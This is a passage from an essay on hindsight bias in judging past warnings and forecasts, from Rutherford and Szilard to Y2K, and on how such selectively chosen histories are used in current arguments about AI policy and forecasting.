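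The defence that a warning was only one of many works only if the others looked as serious. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching because of the cold, which was not a routine objection. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly wrote that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials responsible for preventing terrorism had worried about something much like what happened, and their superiors had ignored them. Someone replied by asking which 50 other things those officials had been worrying about. Historians can often answer that question from the files, but they have to look for warnings about things that never happened.

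The same post describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, which could block a river and cause a flood. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24 per cent thought it should have taken precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57 per cent found the city negligent, and an instruction to avoid hindsight bias lowered this only to 56 per cent. The flood gave participants evidence about the risk that the city did not have when it made its decision.

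### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". Nine years later physicists had a working reactor, and people have quoted him ever since as an expert who was badly wrong.

Reports of Rutherford's words differ. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine (reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The Times version seems to rule out atomic energy for all time, while the other makes a claim only about 1933, which was true.

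Rutherford was talking about experiments in his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

He had also heard such hopes for thirty years. Badash and colleagues quote a chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would light bicycle lamps, and a January 1933 headline, "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". A newspaper reader that September would have seen a prediction of atomic power as another in a long series of mistakes.

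According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy of the nucleus but deliberately discouraged the idea to postpone a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, a fear that Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

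Other evidence counts against Jenkin's explanation. Rutherford once privately told a friend that he slept soundly because, if atoms could be set off in this way, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities for obtaining energy, which he would be unlikely to say if he was trying to hide those possibilities. Jenkin's account also turns a famous misjudgement into foresight, and it is easier to believe that Rutherford foresaw "a new and dreadful war" when we know that one came. Irritation with wild speculation, the explanation Badash and colleagues prefer, seems enough to account for the remark.

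### Szilard's secret patent

Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London. By his own account, Szilard was crossing a street that autumn when he thought of a chain reaction in an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Such a reaction might produce industrial power or bombs. He also took Rutherford a less practical scheme that used charged particles, and told his friend Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office."

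Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and later assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work. The main example in his patent passed a reaction back and forth between carbon and beryllium by means of a double neutron, a particle nobody had observed. He had mentioned uranium and thorium in an earlier draft but removed that passage. A short history can easily turn him into the man who foresaw the atomic bomb while everyone else ignored him, and quoting only the deleted passage could make him look far more prescient than he was.

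On 21 December 1938, after indium too had failed to produce a chain reaction, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his chain-reaction patent. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin that month, and Szilard cancelled the withdrawal five weeks later. An official who read the patent in 1936 could reasonably have put it aside, since it described neither a bomb nor a reactor that would work. Its main value was to Szilard, who had already thought about what to do if somebody discovered a reaction like fission.

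### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to stop publishing on chain reactions, in case their papers helped Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi to put this to Enrico Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why, and Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

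The story has become tidier in retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that uses the episode in an argument about AI, follows Rabi's retort with "Fermi reconsidered". But in Szilard's account, he and Fermi disagreed from that day on. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

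Measurements did more than Rabi's retort to change Fermi's mind. In March, experiments by Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia showed that about two neutrons came out for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Fermi then agreed to delay publication. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results, and Fermi insisted there was no longer any point in waiting.

The success of the chain reaction does not prove that ten per cent was too low, because events with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen. Other able physicists had doubts. Otto Frisch thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction, presumably because the ore would otherwise have destroyed itself. Oppenheimer, however, suggested within minutes of seeing evidence of fission that it should release neutrons.

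In early February 1939, a well-informed person could probably have defended any estimate from Fermi's ten per cent to somewhat better than even. By April, after the neutron measurements, ten per cent would have been hard to defend. In 1933 the same person should have thought atomic power very unlikely by any known method and admitted that they could not estimate the chance of an unknown one. Badash and colleagues note that even the optimists were hoping to make known processes more efficient. None expected an atom to break into large pieces.

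In April 1939 Niels Bohr argued that building an atomic bomb was impractical because separating enough of the rare form of uranium "would take the entire efforts of a country". His forecast was wrong, but the size of the Manhattan Project showed that his estimate of the work involved was closer to the truth than many more hopeful ones.

Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared a German bomb, which Germany never built. The American bomb therefore cannot show that secrecy was necessary, although people often treat Hiroshima as proof that he was right about that too. But his fear that publication would alert the Germans was well founded. A week after the French team published its count of neutrons on 22 April, a conference in Germany decided to secure all the country's uranium. It was reasonable to ask for secrecy when nobody knew what Germany would do.

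### Yudkowsky's "fire alarm"

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the cases of Fermi and Rutherford to argue that people should not wait for a clear sign before preparing for AI as capable as humans. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no event to do the same for AI. The historical part of his argument runs roughly as follows:

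1. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later.
2. People further from the leading project know even less about how close it is.
3. People also said "fifty years" when a technology really was decades away, and they had the same feeling of not knowing how to do it.
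4. So an expert's feeling that something is decades away is poor evidence that it is.
5. So people should not put off preparing until everyone agrees that it is near.

Yudkowsky's cases are weaker than they look. Wright's remark comes from a speech he gave in 1908, when he was famous and could tell it as a joke at his own expense. Fermi's estimate comes from Szilard's much later recollections, and Fermi was already preparing an experiment to test the question. Yudkowsky also describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission" in 1933, when nobody had discovered fission.

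The main objection is that he picked the cases knowing how they ended. Wright's doubts are famous because he flew so soon afterwards. A fair list would include experts who said "fifty years" and were right, and enthusiasts who said "ten years" and were wrong. In a 2017 discussion of the essay on MetaFilter, one reader complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

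Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection, since he says that "fifty years" is not a sign that something is about to happen. A few cases are enough to show that experts can be confident and wrong just before a breakthrough. But he also writes that this is "very often the case", and he does not provide the count that a claim about frequency requires.

A commenter on the essay illustrates the problem with such a selection. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the best forecast is that it will take 20 more rolls on average. Anyone who collected only the last forecast before each success would find that it was always 19 rolls too high, although nobody could have made a better one. The example supports Yudkowsky's third premise, but it also suggests that Wright and Fermi may have reasoned soundly.

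Yudkowsky's best evidence is a question he asked before anyone knew the answer. At a conference where most AI experts on a panel agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One predicted that AI would not score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The prediction held for the two years, but a program reached about 90 per cent later in 2019.

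### The year-2000 problem

Many early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so after 1999 a computer might treat "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent years fixing this, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Others call the warning self-defeating, meaning that it looks mistaken only because people acted on it.

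There is good evidence that unrepaired computers could fail. In February 1999, a technician running a year-2000 test at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally changed the date on a live, unrepaired computer. The plant's monitoring computers crashed, and restoring them took about seven hours, though the reactors were not in danger. In the first months of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

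Italy, Russia, South Korea and many small businesses started Y2K repairs late or did comparatively little, and few of them had serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin has argued that most organisations would have spent less by fixing faults as they appeared. But these countries and businesses had some protection, because many of them used software that American suppliers had already corrected, and some had fewer automated systems that could fail.

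The comparison is still strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts, that power and food supplies would collapse, because badly prepared countries should have suffered at least some failures of that kind. Repairs to bank, payroll and hospital systems probably prevented many expensive errors. Much of the spending on less important systems was probably unnecessary.

### Kennedy's nuclear powers

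At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Thierry (2026), in a thread arguing that AI is not inevitable, attributes the difference to treaties and export controls.

Kennedy had warned of what might happen "unless we are successful" in talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The small number of nuclear powers therefore does not show that he was wrong.

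The outcome does not show that Kennedy was right either. Canada had the knowledge to build a bomb but little interest in doing so, and other countries relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that prevention mattered, because both had begun work towards a weapon in the 1970s before American pressure stopped them. But they are only two countries, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

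### What an outcome can teach about a warning

In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, the founder of 3Com, predicted in InfoWorld magazine that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Parts of it did fail, including the online service AOL, which was down for 19 hours in August 1996, but the internet as a whole kept growing. In 1997 Metcalfe blended a copy of his column with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience.

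A warning defeats itself only if people act because of it and their action prevents the harm. Network companies did add a great deal of capacity, but they had millions of new customers to serve and would have added it anyway, so his prediction can't be defended as a self-defeating warning.

| Response to the warning | Outcome | Example | What it can teach about the warner's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
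| Not heeded | Harm | Challenger's seals | The danger was real. How good the warning was depends on how it compared with others made at the time. |
| Not heeded | No harm | Metcalfe's collapse of the internet | Strong evidence against a confident warning, but weak evidence against one that gave a small chance. |
| Heeded | Harm | The Sheffield tests | The danger was real, but the precautions were inadequate or missed something. |
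| Heeded | No harm | Most year-2000 repairs | Very little by itself. One has to examine the faults people found, or similar cases without precautions. |

The fourth combination causes the most trouble because a false alarm and a successful precaution can look the same. Those who gave the warning can always credit the precautions, while sceptics can always claim that nothing would have happened without them. The Peach Bottom case is useful because someone accidentally tested an unrepaired system.

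### Famous predictions that may not be real

The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote one of the best-known failed predictions about the internet. In Newsweek in February 1995, he ridiculed the idea that people would buy books and newspapers online, and wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Much of the article described the internet of 1995 fairly well, which was full of unedited information and had no widely trusted way to pay. Stoll's mistake was to treat these faults as permanent. In 2010 he called the article a howler.

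Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, probably never said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". Nobody has found the remark in his speeches or papers. IBM has suggested that it came from a shareholders' meeting in 1953, when his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a new machine. The company had expected five orders and got 18. If that is the source, people have retold a report of unexpectedly good sales as a failure to foresee demand for computers.

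Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, apparently said in 1977 that no one had any reason to have a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer to run the house, controlling things such as the lights and doors, and that his own family used computers at home. He gave this explanation after personal computers had succeeded, so he had a motive to soften the remark. But it fits the way people talked about home automation in the 1970s, and Digital's later difficulties with personal computers are not evidence of which meaning he had in mind.

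## How histories with known endings are used to argue about AI

Since 2024, people with opposing views on AI policy have used the history of earlier technologies to support their positions. Some call for a new Manhattan Project. Others expect fears of AI to look as silly one day as fears of the radio do now. Still others hope that governments will restrain AI as they restrained supersonic airliners. They all choose their examples knowing how those ended, but nobody can know how AI will turn out.

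### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race for advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to the Oak Ridge laboratory, which the original project had founded. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes both. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by Wright's department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

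The historical premise is that a government can get a decisive technology before its enemy by concentrating money and talent on one goal. The United States got the bomb first, but its success was far from certain, and Germany was not close behind. A government starting such a programme for AI would be in the position Vannevar Bush was in in April 1941, when he did not know whether a bomb would work in time or what the Germans were doing.

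People also choose the Manhattan Project as a model because it succeeded. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, asks why they so seldom cite the War on Cancer, the research campaign the US government began in 1971. Many cancers are now treatable and researchers learned a great deal, but cancer still kills so many people that the campaign looks like a failure. To judge how well large government programmes work, people would have to count both projects.

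Wellerstein mainly objects that people who call for a new Manhattan Project forget what the old one was like. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the project before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so Congress had hardly any oversight while the cost rose to five times the estimate. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite the secrecy. The Americans began the work to deter a German bomb but used the weapon on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people discussed wartime policy, and the War Department did not set up a committee on post-war problems until May 1945.

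Supporters can reply that they want the Manhattan Project's scale and urgency, not its secrecy. These are hard to separate, because Vannevar Bush got money quickly partly by not asking Congress for it. Wellerstein would accept another such project only against a threat comparable to the one people feared from a Nazi bomb. The project's success in 1945 is not evidence about whether Chinese AI poses such a threat today.

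### Different lessons from the same project

Other writers have drawn different lessons from the Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasises the Army, which built and guarded the secret cities so that scientists could work. Wellerstein's figures support this, since the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 per cent of the money and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4 per cent. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the real lessons were talent and steady research funding. But the funding was not steady, since the government spent very little on fission before 1942 compared with the project's final cost of about $2 billion.

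Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a moral responsibility for what they build. In the 1940s, they had more influence when they promoted weapons than when they opposed them. Mark Oliphant and Ernest Lawrence helped start the American bomb project, but officials never took seriously the Chicago scientists who questioned the bomb's use in 1945, and Truman overruled the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb.

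Some opponents of an AI project also argue from hindsight. Another essay on Common Dreams objects that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project got going. The German army did decide against a major weapons programme in early 1942, but the Allies didn't know that. The German decision is a good reason to check whether a rival is really racing, but it is not evidence that the scientists of 1942 were wrong to fear a German bomb.

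Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses Einstein's letter to Roosevelt to suggest that a warning can start the race it is meant to guard against. The article says the letter led to the Manhattan Project, which overstates its effect, since the Uranium Committee's first funding was only $6,000. It also describes Germany as "already at war in Europe" when Einstein wrote, but the letter is dated 2 August 1939, a month before the invasion of Poland. Both mistakes make the letter look more like the start of a race to build the bomb than it did that summer.

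### Whether AI resembles the bomb

Gibbons focuses more on how AI differs from nuclear weapons than on how the Manhattan Project ended. She finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage within half an hour, while the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a powerful capability to the public.

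AI also differs from the atomic bomb in who controls it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, accepts that there is a race, as there was for fission, but thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* criticises the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that the White House has compared to the Manhattan Project. CAFE points out that the wartime government owned its bomb and was fighting a war that Congress had declared, whereas the Genesis Mission relies on private partners whose commercial terms are still undecided. These differences are real, but CAFE's other complaint, that the government is bypassing Congress, applies to the Manhattan Project as well.

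### Tooze on comforting endings

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that historical comparisons mislead people by comforting them. People who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story that ends tolerably. Fascism lost, and the West managed the nuclear arms race and won the Cold War. Tooze thinks that leaving these endings unsaid adds to the comfort. He also notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima. In a Chinese version of his argument, Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的"曼哈顿计划"* (2026), he writes that the White House compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project to create urgency and drama, but also some reassurance.

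Wellerstein's essay contains some evidence for this. He searched Google's collection of digitised books for phrases such as "a new Manhattan Project" and found that they were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell, when the danger seemed to have passed. Other changes could explain the timing, but it is what Tooze would predict.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also serve as a warning. Gibbons notes that people often use the comparison to stress the risk of extinction, and the Common Dreams essay against a new Manhattan Project says the first brought the world to the brink of annihilation. The nuclear arms race is also not over, so its tolerable outcome so far may not last. In *Strange Stability*, Benjamin Wilson also questions who shaped the story of how experts managed the race. According to Matias's (2026) summary of the book, some of those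 experts advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers.

Tooze believes AI is a new situation, driven by private greed and risky finance. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. But to describe the new situation, he refers to *Dr Strangelove* and *The Big Short*, films that end in nuclear war and the crash of 2008. Frightening endings like these are as little help as comforting ones in predicting how AI will turn out.

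### Fears that proved exaggerated

Other writers openly use history to reassure readers about AI. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history "a helpful guide" and claims in her headline that technology makes lives better, not worse. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, says that every new technology has brought an overblown panic. He cites 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they could soon reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, had already used this pattern to advise governments to hold off on laws about generative AI until the hysteria passed.

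The evidence that fears of new technology are exaggerated depends on which technologies people examine. Feifer (2018) and a collaborator spent years reading old warnings about what he calls "dozens of innovations now taken for granted" for the podcast *Pessimists Archive*. He concluded that the effects of innovations are almost never as bad as people predict. But people take an innovation for granted because it turned out to be tolerable. If people had withdrawn every harmful innovation, anyone searching the rest would find only exaggerated fears, no matter how many of the original fears had been right.

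Leaded petrol was once in almost every car, and chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, were in almost every fridge. People who warned about them were right, and governments phased both out. People now take cars for granted partly because critics such as Ralph Nader, who attacked their safety in 1965, got manufacturers and governments to change them. An archive of exaggerated fears would have to separate warnings that helped prevent the harm they predicted from foolish ones. No archive could include a technology that had killed everyone, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence against the worst fears about AI.

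Kitson also treats an unfinished story as a finished one. The newspapers were wrong that computers would soon enslave anyone, but whether people will keep control of computers is the question now in dispute. A reader in 1975 could have made the same mistake about the perceptron.

Whether a past fear looks justified can also depend on how long a period one considers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The industrial revolution eventually made people much richer, but for about three decades before the 1840s, profits rose while wages and living standards did not. A skilled cloth-cutter who feared for his livelihood in 1812 may have been right about the rest of his life. The Washington Times (2026) makes a similar concession, calling worries about inequality reasonable because earlier progress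 brought the same disparities. Its argument for accepting these disparities implies that the people who predicted them were right.

Transformer argues that opponents of AI will fail to stop it, which could be true even if their fears are correct. The Luddites numbered only a few thousand out of perhaps a million textile workers, and far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose from it. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Transformer acknowledges that AI may be different, because it threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals who have much more political influence than the Luddites had. One reader replied that Plato was wrong about writing, but critics of social media algorithms were essentially right.

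Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes the machine-breakers as people who refused to let corporations alone decide how to use new technology. This is fairer than treating them as fools. They certainly shared the essay's concern for workers' livelihoods, but its concern for democratic institutions fits them less well because it comes from present arguments about AI.

### Technologies that people stopped

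In a thread of September 2026, Thierry uses history for the opposite purpose. He lists technologies that societies stopped or confined to a niche, and concludes that people can still decide how fast AI spreads and what it is used for. Besides nuclear weapons, his cases include:

- **Gene splicing.** Scientists halted some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975.
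- **Human cloning.** Dozens of countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no credible case.
- **Blinding lasers.** China was marketing one when it and other major powers agreed to a ban in 1995.
- **Supersonic airliners.** Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and the United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973.
- **German nuclear power.** It once supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

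Thierry also chose his cases by how they ended. A fair test would start with every technology that people had called unstoppable, including those they tried and failed to restrict, such as encryption, and count how many were stopped. In the thread, he doesn't name anyone who called human cloning or blinding lasers unstoppable at the time. The early gene-splicing rules only delayed the research, which resumed and became the basis of a large industry. Some of the endings are also provisional. For example, the United States is now easing its supersonic flight ban for quieter aircraft.

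His examples still refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a useful technology, because one counterexample is enough. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, which he also lists, refute Kitson's claim that the fears are always overblown. But neither list gives a probability for AI.

That probability depends on how closely AI resembles the technologies on the list. Airlines had ordinary jets, Germany had other sources of electricity, and chemical companies, after years of saying chlorofluorocarbons had no replacement, found one once a ban was coming. The Mechanize essay would put all of these among technologies with substitutes. Thierry's best reply is that the most advanced AI models need huge numbers of chips, only a few companies can make those chips, and the US government already restricts who may buy them. This argument relies on present conditions, so it doesn't depend on how any earlier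 case ended.

### Two official histories of the perceptron

AI researchers also argue over the history of their own field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what Rosenblatt's machines could do. For example, a simple perceptron can't detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total is above a threshold. Both weights must be above the threshold for it to respond to either input alone. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. The sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, and the machine wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

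A network with an extra layer can solve this problem, but in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training one. Minsky and Papert suspected that such extensions would be unproductive, which turned out to be wrong, although their proofs are still correct. Olazaran found that the official history conflated the proofs with the suspicion, treating the proofs as having shown that further progress was impossible. Researchers in the area had interpreted the proofs in various ways. Triple Ampersand (2020) explains this as a difference between two "modes" of describing a controversy, one for official histories and one for the research area.

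After neural networks revived in the 1980s, a story about rivalry became popular. Papert told it as a fairy tale in a 1988 essay, which Daily Papert reprints as *One AI or Many?* Two sisters, one natural (neural networks) and one artificial, are equally admired until the rich Lord DARPA, named after the Defense Department's research agency, arrives with his money. The jealous artificial sister wants the natural one dead, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. Because Snow White survives, nobody would have chosen this fairy tale in 1975, when neural networks still seemed to have failed.

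In the earlier history, neural networks failed because mathematics showed that they had to, while in the later one, rivals nearly ended work on a promising idea. Each history explains the outcome that people knew when they told it. The later success of neural networks has even changed what counts as AI in some accounts. Triple Ampersand reports a common view that *Perceptrons* led to an "AI winter", a decade and a half without AI research, but researchers in symbolic AI worked throughout those years.

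The later revival of neural networks does not show that more money in 1970 would have made them succeed sooner. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Minsky was right about the machines of his time. The commenter writes that control systems for aircraft and factories are still collections of small, specialised programs, and that the companies now using large neural networks to drive robots have immensely more computing power than researchers had then.

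### What forecasters expected in 2022

Neural networks eventually succeeded largely through scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. This success is easy to call obvious now, and the Mechanize essay comes close to doing so when it presents GPT-4 as following soon after enough computing power became available. If it was obvious, then by 2022, when large language models were already well known, well-informed people should have been expecting rapid progress.

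The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people between June and October 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to four of the results.

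| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely result would not show that the forecasts were bad, but four together are stronger evidence that they were. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because one general advance could raise every score. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four can't be greater than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3 per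 cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent.

Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply timid about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Some of the rule's success came on questions about things that change slowly, so its overall performance doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results.

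Learning that AI reached the gold-medal standard should raise one's estimate of how likely this was in 2022, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 95 per cent probability that AI's chance of gold was 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent probability that it was 27 per cent, which averages to the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent. After the gold medal, the forecaster should revise that average to about 16 per cent. Someone who calls the result obvious needs some other reason to believe that the evidence of 2022 strongly supported it.

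How people described AI progress afterwards depended partly on whether they had the forecasts in front of them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had them, wrote that its participants had underestimated AI and called the Olympiad result the most surprising of the four. In May 2026 The Washington Times wrote of people who would rather pretend that AI is not coming to change their lives, as if anyone willing to look could see the future. The newspaper was discussing daily life as a whole rather than a mathematics contest, but most of the 2022 forecasters did not expect what happened, even though they were willing to look.

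Participants in the tournament who made more accurate short-term forecasts were about as worried about long-term catastrophes as the others, with all the correlations close to zero. These results give little support to people who worried about AI before 2022 and might now feel vindicated by its rapid progress.

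## Ways of recovering the uncertainty people had at the time

The obvious remedies for hindsight bias work badly. Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to, and a warning about the bias did not help Mandel's mock jurors. People who are warned learn which way they are likely to err, but not by how much, and they get nothing new to think about. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which people found it hard to simulate ignorance even when they had an incentive to do so.

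Editing a finished text for signs of hindsight is also difficult. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had two trained annotators mark passages in 50 news articles that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader. The annotators agreed more about whether an article contained hindsight bias than about any of the other eight, with a score of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they agreed least about which words carried it, with an overlap of 0.33. An editor may sense that a history makes its ending look predictable but not know which sentences to change.

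### Giving reasons for other outcomes

Asking people why something else might have happened reduces hindsight bias somewhat. Slovic and Fischhoff used this method to weaken the bias in judgments about scientific results. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) tried a similar method with 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and gave probabilities for three possible diagnoses. The researchers told some of them which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probabilities they would have given without knowing. Some participants also had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those told the "correct" diagnosis, fewer showed the bias if they had written reasons, but the bias did not disappear and the difference was only just statistically significant.

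Asking people for more reasons why events could have ended differently can increase hindsight bias. It did when Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked for ten thoughts about other endings to the Gurkha war instead of two. People apparently judge how likely other endings were by how hard it is to think of them. Sanna and his co-workers also had people furrow their brows while listing alternatives, which makes thinking feel harder, and this increased the bias too.

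Historians can avoid some of this difficulty by taking alternatives from documents instead of inventing them. The American committee that reported on uranium in May 1941 saw no chance of a bomb before 1945, and explained why. A historian who works through its reasons is doing much the same as the neuropsychologists, but with better material, because the reasons were recorded at the time.

### Exaggerating contingency

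Thinking about alternatives can also lead to the opposite error, overestimating how likely they were. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked experts to judge how likely a peaceful or a more violent ending had been as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 went on. Some experts considered the violent endings in detail, for example by separating local from wider war and conventional from nuclear war. They judged violence more likely than experts who treated it as a single possibility, and their probabilities could add up to more than 100 per cent. Experts who were more open to alternative histories were more prone to this mistake.

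Suppose a historian gives peace a 70 per cent chance and war 30 per cent. When asked about particular kinds of war, she gives a local conventional war 20 per cent, a wider conventional war 15 per cent and a nuclear war 10 per cent. Each figure seems modest, but together they raise the chance of war to 45 per cent and the total to 115 per cent. Describing each possibility separately makes it easier to imagine, and nothing prompts her to lower her other estimates to compensate.

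Accounts that emphasise contingency can make readers overestimate the chance of failure. The American bomb project could have stalled over Conant's doubts, its first Army commander or the failed plutonium design, and a reader who dwells on each of these may conclude that success was extremely unlikely. Fischhoff required the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to 100 per cent, which makes the estimates consistent with one another. They may still be skewed if the historian described the failures more vividly than the ways the project could have recovered from them.

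### Forecasts, budgets, bets and minutes

Documents written before the outcome are usually better evidence of people's uncertainty than anyone's attempt to forget what happened. Dated forecasts, such as those about OSI in 1985 or AI in 2022, are the most direct evidence. But forecasters answer only the questions somebody thought to ask, and their answers are often vague, as many predictions of a Soviet bomb were.

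Budgets show how much people were willing to spend on a technology before they knew how it would turn out. The Uranium Committee received $6,000 in February 1940, which suggests that the government was not convinced a bomb was coming. The sum may have been small because officials thought a bomb very unlikely, or because the next experiment was cheap.

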